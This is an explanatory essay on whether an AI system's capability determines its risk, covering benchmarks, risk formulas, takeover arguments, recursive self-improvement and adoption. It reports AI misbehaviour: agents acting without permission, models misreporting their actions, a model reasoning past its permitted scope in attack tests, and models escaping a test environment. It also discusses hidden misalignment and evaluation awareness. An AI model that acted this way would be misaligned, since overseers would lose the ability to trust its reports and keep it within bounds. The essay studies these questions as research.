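# Does the capability of an AI system determine its social impact and its risk?

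## What capability means and what is in dispute

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when someone gives it a task and equips it for the work. Developers and outside testers measure capability mostly with sets of test problems and rank systems by the results. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, get the highest scores, and those scores have risen fast. Several laws and company policies now set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards.

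Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about an AI system's effects on society from its capability. A fraud or a cyberattack may need a capable tool, but it also needs someone to attempt it, a way into the target and a defence that fails. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has yet established and partly about words. People often use "capability", "power" and "risk" interchangeably, and they can mean quite different things when they say that "capability matters".

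### One model in two jobs

Suppose a building firm subscribes to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and uses it in two ways. The bookkeeper asks it questions in a chat window, such as which invoices are overdue or how to word a reminder. The firm also connects the same model to its payment system, where it works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays the suppliers.

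The model is the same in both jobs, so its capability is too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers draw out its best performance and give it enough resources. By that definition, the chat assistant is capable of operating payment software even though nobody has connected it to any.

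Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. Suppose the model could look up a missing order number but usually pays the invoice anyway. A capability test would show that it can look up the number, but only observing the agent at work would show that it usually doesn't. Stix and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything.

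Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that misalignment and danger can occur separately. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while a model that breaks a rule in an effort to be helpful may harm nobody.

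The two jobs differ most in their affordances, which are the tools, permissions, data and connections that people give a system. Stix and colleagues treat permissions separately, because an agent can have a working connection to a social media site and still lack authority to post there. The firm could make the same distinction by letting the agent prepare payments that only the owner can release.

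Affordances are part of the deployment context, along with the users, purpose, oversight and surrounding defences. For the payment agent, this context includes who may give instructions, whether anyone reviews the day's transfers and whether the bank holds unusual ones. Purpose can matter a great deal even within one institution. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that transliterates archive documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets.

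Reach is the number of people or decisions that a system affects. The agent has little reach in one firm with 40 suppliers. If a software vendor sells the same agent to 10,000 firms, a flaw in its behavior recurs in all of them. Power is the ability to change the world or control what others do, and it may come from authority, money or trust as well as skill. The agent has power over the suppliers because the owner gave it a login, and a much simpler program with the same login would have nearly as much. Whether greater intelligence would bring power by itself is a separate dispute.

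### How researchers measure capability

The most common way to measure capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, scored 99.9% with a proprietary harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, but 62.7% on the benchmark's neutral set-up. The gap between the two scores measures how much the harness contributes.

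METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI capability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart.

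The estimated doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian, who recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

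METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful.

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can still be compared after they reach the top of any single test. The index has no unit, so Epoch AI converts each value into the score that a model at that level should get on each benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering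 alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164, so a firm that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would pick the one that scores lower on that work.

Capability can also be this uneven within a single line of work, so we often can't say how capable a system is without naming the task. OpenAI tracks how well its agents can do AI research, partly out of concern about recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

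### Three meanings of "capability matters"

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for treating capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves. Better performance leads to harm only through a chain of people, targets and circumstances. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and a poor guide to how likely or consequential its use would be. The building firm's model is equally skilled with payment software in both jobs, but it can directly cause a financial loss in only one of them.

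With that distinction in hand, the phrase "capability matters" divides into three claims.

The weakest claim is that capability is necessary for some harms. For example, an agent that cannot operate a firm's payment software cannot use it to drain the firm's account. Such a claim is always about a particular harm and the minimum skill it requires, which may be low. A simple script that paid every invoice it received could also empty the account.

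A much stronger claim is that capability is sufficient for harm. The chat assistant is a counterexample, and CSIS gives larger ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it. The best reply is that a capable enough system might itself obtain whatever is missing. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future systems will persuade people to grant them more access or will get around restrictions. Even then, the harm would depend on someone granting access or a restriction failing, so the claim is closer to true for very capable systems but still false as a general rule.

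The remaining claim, a statistical one, is that a forecaster who could learn only one fact about a system before predicting harm should learn its capability. Whether this is true depends on what the forecaster is comparing. If 500 firms all use the same model, its capability cannot explain why three of them lost money, but differences in permissions and review might. Capability may well be the best predictor when the comparison is between 20 models of very different skill that all have the same access.

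One can consistently accept that capability is necessary for a harm while denying that it is sufficient or that it predicts the harm. Suppose a kind of loss can occur only where the model can operate payment software, and every model on the market can do so. Capability is then necessary for every such loss, but it is not sufficient, since most firms lose nothing. It also doesn't help predict which firms will lose money, because every model has it. Capability is more useful for prediction when only the newest models could cause a harm. The arrival of the skill may then remove the last obstacle, and a forecaster would want to know about it before almost anything else.

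### A formula for harmful events

A short formula keeps the parts separate:

expected harmful events = attempts × chance of success × share not stopped

It is a simpler version of a method that Jackson and colleagues describe, which models each scenario by how often someone starts it, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm results. The simpler version leaves out the size of the harm, so it counts a €200 loss the same as a bankruptcy.

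Suppose that dishonest employees, across all the firms with such payment agents, try 1,000 times in a year to have the agent pay a supplier that does not exist. An attempt succeeds if the agent gets the payment past the software's approval rules. A manager or the bank may still stop the payment after that. All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Share not stopped | Expected events |
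|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| More capable agent | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| More capable agent, better checks | 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Model without access to payments | 1,000 | 0% | any | 0 |

If nothing else changes, a tenfold rise in skill produces ten times the harm. Raising the share of attempts stopped from 90% to 99% cancels that increase, because the share that gets through falls from 10% to 1%. An expected value of 1 is an average, so there may be no events or several. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one event is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

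The zero in the last row covers only payments that the model makes. An employee could still cause the same loss by asking the chat assistant how to forge an invoice and then sending the money himself. That case needs a separate calculation that uses the employee's access instead of the model's.

### Why the factors move together

The table changes one factor at a time, but in practice several usually change together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified, because skills tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Similarly, an agent that has become better at getting a payment past the approval rules may also have become better at making it look ordinary to the bank. Modelling these links is laborious because five parameters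 have ten pairs that might be linked, and ten parameters have forty-five.

Capability can also change who attempts an attack. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. CSIS pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder below a gate, where the rungs are money, expertise, materials and authority, and some are missing. A model that supplies what is missing lets new people reach the gate, but it helps much less if they also lack things no model can supply. The same model can therefore pose very different risks in the hands of a novice and of a state.

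Risk and impact also depend on what a system has access to. Stix and colleagues expect that as systems improve, economic and strategic pressure will lead organisations to use them in higher-stakes settings with broader permissions. After a year without mistakes, the building firm's owner might well stop reviewing the agent's payments. A system can also occasionally take access that nobody granted. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had found a way out of an isolated environment and onto the internet.

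Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the more capable agent attracts twice as many attempts, and that owners relax and stop only 80% of the bad payments. The result is 2,000 × 10% × 20%, or 40 events, compared with 10 in the table. The extra harm comes from more attempts and weaker oversight, but the improvement in the model caused both. Greater capability can also reduce harm, because banks can use the same models to spot fraud, and an owner who reads about a powerful new agent may keep it away from the accounts.

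The formula applies to one route to harm at a time. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal equation, because how much each factor matters depends on the route. People can do severe damage by misusing a system with little autonomy, and fairly limited systems can become hard to control when organisations deploy them at scale. Some processes, such as gradually becoming dependent on automated decisions, involve no "attempts" to count.

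### The three positions

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which factor will change most and how much the others will change in response. Some think capability determines the risk, because only very capable systems make catastrophe possible and because enough capability would eventually overcome defences and limits on access. Others think the effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy along with the changes in work and institutions that make it useful, so a strong system may change little for years. A third group thinks weak systems can do great harm, because an institution can give a crude program authority over thousands of people and leave nobody able to correct it.

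## The case that capability decides the risk

People who hold this position accept that harm also depends on access and defences. But they argue that weak systems cannot cause the worst outcomes, and that the other conditions for harm tend to be met as systems get stronger.

### Harms that need a minimum of skill

An employee with no special skill can forge an invoice, but taking power from a government that has an army requires a long series of difficult steps. A weak AI system has practically no chance of completing them, however many times it tries.

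Once systems approach the necessary skill, the risk can rise quickly. In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 50 steps in a row and a failure at any step ends it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one attack in 200. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, and real defenders have more time to notice a long attack, so the true curve could be flatter or steeper. But the threshold argument implies this general pattern, in which risk stays low over a long range of capability and then rises steeply.

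If the danger begins only above a threshold of capability, a long record without a disaster is weak evidence about the next model's risk, because systems below the threshold would have produced the same record. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the true risk can keep rising until it materialises, and that the absence of a disaster should lower our estimate only modestly.

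An assurance of safety based on what a model cannot do also stops holding when the model improves. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks in support of its claim that the model could not undermine the company's checks on its alignment. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, the company placed that model below its threshold for novel weapons because the model lacked open-ended scientific reasoning. These limitations may be good reasons for both conclusions, but they will probably disappear as models improve.

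The threshold argument covers only harms that need a lot of skill, and how much they need depends on the defences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares controlling AI to computer security. A good password and some caution about strange emails will keep out most criminals, but not a national intelligence service that has decided to get in. The group, which forecasts AI development, therefore expects today's methods of control to work while AI is close to human level and to fail later. But defenders will also have better systems, which may raise the threshold. The argument alone doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

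### Premises about skill and premises about goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic version of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). One premise is that machines could become far better thinkers than people, partly because of their hardware. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) repeats some of Bostrom's comparisons. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run 2 billion cycles in that time, and software is far easier to copy or edit than a brain.

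Bostrom's other main premises are about goals. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. So even in this classical version, capability makes flaws in a system's goals dangerous when they would otherwise be a nuisance, but it doesn't create bad goals.

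Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the funder Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | Capability |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Economics and competition |
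| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Goals and training methods |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | Propensity and deployment, with capability |
| Such power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Capability compared with human defences |
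| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | A judgement of value |

Capability is the whole of one premise and part of two more. The premises form a chain, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities, one for each premise given those before it. If each were 60%, the product would be a little under 5%. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in April 2021, a figure he called subjective and highly unstable, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Someone certain that very capable systems are coming could still reach a much lower figure if they thought alignment was easier or expected people to correct mistakes in time.

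Carlsmith relies more on the difference between passive damage and active opposition than on the comparison between humans and other apes, to which he gives only limited weight. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but an agent that wanted to keep its power would actively resist efforts to take it away, and a more capable agent would resist more effectively. His argument also doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, so evidence for gradual progress doesn't refute it.

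### Three ways that capability can raise risk

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes three mechanisms by which capability could raise the risk.

One risk is hidden misalignment. A language model can reason in written text, which people can read, and in its internal computations, which they mostly can't. The author expects this opaque reasoning to improve as models improve, which would make them more likely to deceive and work against their developers without the developers noticing the problem or training it away. He also expects developers to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for the result, and from designs that carry information between steps in a form nobody can read. Those last two reasons concern how developers obtain capability, and the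 author agrees that risk would be substantially lower if a company reached the same performance with readable reasoning.

Another is wider use. People will give better systems more work, higher-stakes work and greater affordances, while checking less of what they do.

The last is a greater ability to gain power, which the author divides into several stages. An AI working where its developer put it might quietly weaken computer security or spoil safety research. A more capable one might escape the developer's control. Even then, it would have to outcompete humanity to take over, which would be very hard even if the company had been as reckless as possible.

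Because capability raises risk in several ways, the author expects risk to climb steeply around the time AI can replace large parts of human mental work. He guesses that systems that make AI research go 3 times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to 5% for systems that make it go 10 times faster, and to 25% for systems only just able to automate it completely.

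These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has measured anything like them. They include lesser harms, converted into an equivalent chance of takeover. He assumes that the company makes no specific effort against misalignment beyond the obvious, but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. He calls the numbers very uncertain and heavily dependent on the details of the systems. They mainly show how steeply he expects the risk to rise, since going from 3 times to 10 times multiplies it by 20.

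He also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. A company might therefore have a badly misaligned model that still lacks the skill or access to do much harm. If the company's tests can detect the misalignment, that would be a good time to find it.

### How capability changes the deployment context

People use more capable systems more widely, so capability is one of the causes of a system's deployment context. This mechanism is the most directly relevant to the disagreement about capability and context.

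The building firm's owner, for example, might reasonably stop reviewing the agent's payments. Suppose the review takes an hour a day. That hour is well spent if the agent gets one payment in 20 wrong, but if it gets one in 20,000 wrong, the owner will probably stop checking, and then nobody will catch the bad payment. A misaligned agent with an excellent record would therefore face less oversight than one that often makes mistakes.

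Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's figure that the number of lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can hire more reviewers or accept slower work, but it will also be tempted to have AI do some of the reviewing.

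AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters, rather than the most careful, will set the pace. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting sepsis needs long meetings, an official decision and training for its doctors. But one study the group cites found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most, and that little stops AI companies from using their own latest models.

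These surveys measure how many people use AI but not how much they let it do. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems counts as a user but still makes the decision. Slow adoption in the wider economy is also a serious objection, though it is weaker inside an AI company, where the developer and the user are the same organisation.

If wider use matters as much as Redwood Research thinks, capability will predict risk better than its direct effects would suggest, because it also leads to much of the access and trust that harm requires. But people decide whether to grant that access and trust, and they could decide differently. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was better at complex tasks than its predecessor. This shows that capability alone doesn't determine how a system is used, though one decision, made while the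 company was under close scrutiny, doesn't show that restraint will be normal.

### Whether more capable models are more misaligned

OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are some of the best public evidence on hidden misalignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task.

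This suggests that some capability and some misbehaviour have a common source. The persistence an agent needs to finish long tasks may also lead it to work around restrictions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that balancing persistence against permission remains difficult. The case only partly supports Redwood's mechanism, because OpenAI found the problem before release. The company also hasn't established the cause, which could be how it trained this one model.

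Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated security tests on several OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, in a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

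Completing an attack requires both willingness and skill. A weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer attacks, so we can't tell from the percentages how much of this striking increase came from greater willingness. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Someone estimating total risk may not need to separate willingness from skill, since harm requires both, but testing the narrower claim that better models have worse inclinations does require separating them.

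Anthropic's results on inclinations suggest the opposite. *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview improved on essentially all of the safety measures in an audit of about 2,300 sessions, often by large margins. Anthropic still rated its misalignment risk as very low but higher than that of any earlier model. A model can behave better in tests and still pose more risk, because it would be more capable when it failed or because people will trust it with more. This fits Redwood's points about use and power better than its point about hidden misalignment.

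Anthropic's later documents follow no simple trend. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model and its tests, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. But Opus 5 is a poor test of how greater capability affects risk, because it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low risk.

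All of these findings depend on tests that may get less reliable as models improve. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it may lead the model to behave unusually well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this problem in Opus 4.8. It adds that monitors of written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down, and that most of the evaluators come from the same model family and may share its assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model acts less carefully in a simulation than it would with a real target.

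The evidence that more capable models tend to have worse inclinations is mixed. The evidence that a given bad inclination does more damage in a more capable model is stronger. Neither kind of test can rule out that a model is successfully hiding its aims, which is the possibility that worries Redwood most.

### Whether errors become more coherent

A misaligned system is most dangerous when it pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study involving researchers at Anthropic, tested whether the mistakes of better models look like that. They split a model's error into two parts:

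error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If the building firm's agent charges an invoice to the same wrong account every time, its error is all bias. If it picks a different account on each run, much of its error is variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

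Researchers gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and measured how much the answers varied. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, and the tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

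Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bigger models reduced bias much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

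The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That counts against the most direct route from capability to a scheming machine, but it doesn't show that better models are safe. Error-incoherence is the proportion of total error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has bias² of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and a better one has 0.05 of each. Incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though total error falls by three quarters and variance halves.

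The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training objectives behind them were sound. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate, because a more capable model would learn the flawed objective more exactly. The study therefore provides more evidence about how models fail when they have the right goal than about whether training will give them a wrong one. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending money.

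### Recursive self-improvement

Until now, people have done most of the work of designing new technologies. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, would change that, and it is the main reason people who hold this position expect AI to differ from earlier technologies. AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to eventually produce models so capable that current arguments about what AI can't do will be moot. It expects the growth in capability to be continuous but very fast.

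The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers could carry out this process, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code. They also warn that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show that such a process has started.

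If it did start, it could squeeze several generations of progress into a short period. Cunningham and colleagues expect this would leave less time to set up safeguards and could give one company or government far better systems than everyone else. Laws and institutions might also lag behind.

Their model describes the loop in simple terms. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers to find better algorithms. Progress speeds up on its own, without any growth in staff or computing power, if

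return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

If the value is below 1, progress continues but slows unless people keep adding resources. On this model, even fully automated research might not cause an intelligence explosion, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines.

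The researchers have estimates for two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate the third term at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

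They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Over 16 points, a gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold, while 15% would compound to more than ninefold. The researchers think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic has passed the point where Redwood's author puts the risk at 0.25%, because his scale refers to the speed of AI research as a whole, and labour is only part of what research needs.

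The calculation is quite fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Substituting that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing power used for internal coding suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and the researchers think the gain per point has been rising.

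Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 study were more cautious about a related question. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

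Most of the evidence against this view concerns things AI can't speed up. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on writing code and half on running experiments. Making the coding 10 times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic's bottleneck in code review is an example. OpenAI might face the same limit, because its agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code for serving models. New algorithms may also need larger training runs or better data before they help much. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

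Anthropic sees three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The trend could stall, which the company thinks unlikely; AI could keep raising productivity while people control the direction; or AI could build its own successors entirely by itself. Anthropic places itself in the second, where a firm of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more, which would be an enormous change even if AI never built its own successor.

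A self-sustaining loop might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely in the near term for work that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics, than for messier work. AI research could then advance quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. They add that a narrow system might still find a way to learn from far fewer examples while improving its scores, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

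## The case that effects depend on adoption

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for judging AI by its adoption rather than its capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. Even if AI research speeds up enormously, they expect hospitals, law firms and builders to take decades to work out what to do with the results.

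### Four stages from a model to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from an older theory of how innovations spread. Their account begins with methods and capabilities, continues through products and early adoption, and ends with adaptation, in which organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software for each stage, a way to measure it and the main causes of delay.

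| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | AI code editors | Uplift studies | Unreliability, and the last steps needed to make a product usable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and concern for safety |
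| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The building firm's payment agent had been through two of these stages before the firm saw it. A developer trained a model that could read invoices, and a vendor added approval rules and a record of each payment. During early adoption, the bookkeeper finds out which invoices the agent gets wrong. Adaptation would take longer. The firm might drop its monthly payment run and give the bookkeeper a different job, while insurers and courts settled who pays for the agent's mistakes. When the developer releases a better model, only the first stage improves immediately.

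In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan said that the adaptation stage takes decades and has not really started, even among programmers, who took up coding agents early. He speculated that if agents could write very large programs without bugs, companies might make their own software and have little need for software firms.

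Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers slow the first stage, the development of methods, by neglecting unfashionable ideas, as they did with neural networks for decades. But delay at this stage matters least to the argument. They say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other stages would still be slow.

### Reliability and caution

A model can often do a task long before anyone can depend on it to, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. Suppose the payment agent handles 98% of invoices correctly, which would be an excellent test score. A firm with 5,000 invoices a year would still make 100 wrong payments, and the bookkeeper could find them only by checking every invoice. The agent would save little labour until it made far fewer mistakes or could flag the invoices that needed checking.

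Closing this gap usually takes experience from real use, which can be slow to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each round of testing only so far. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra separates two causes of this kind of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a product still has faults.

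Much of what an organisation's staff know is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop the organisation from sharing the rest. Developers may therefore have to adapt a product separately for each industry, and sometimes for each firm.

Fields in which errors do serious harm tend to adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions about their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none use transformers, the design behind today's language models.

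Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason adoption is slow, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

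The list is good evidence about courts, insurers and hospitals that buy prediction tools, but not about AI in general. AI Futures Project regards it as a relic of the 2010s, when such tools seemed to be among the few uses for AI. A doctor can now consult a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy a tool.

### What happened when factories got electricity

Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam equipment with electric generators but left the rest of the factory as it was. They gained little because the machines still did the same work in the same places.

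Unlike steam power, electricity is easy to move around a building, so owners could put power wherever the work required it. The large gains came from using this flexibility to arrange the whole factory as a production line. To do this, owners had to change the buildings, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's finding that the benefits were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

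In his keynote, Narayanan used the example to argue against the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. If the building firm keeps its forms, approvals and monthly schedule, a payment agent will only speed up one step. The firm might gain more from a new way of dealing with suppliers that nobody would have designed for a human clerk, but someone has to invent it first.

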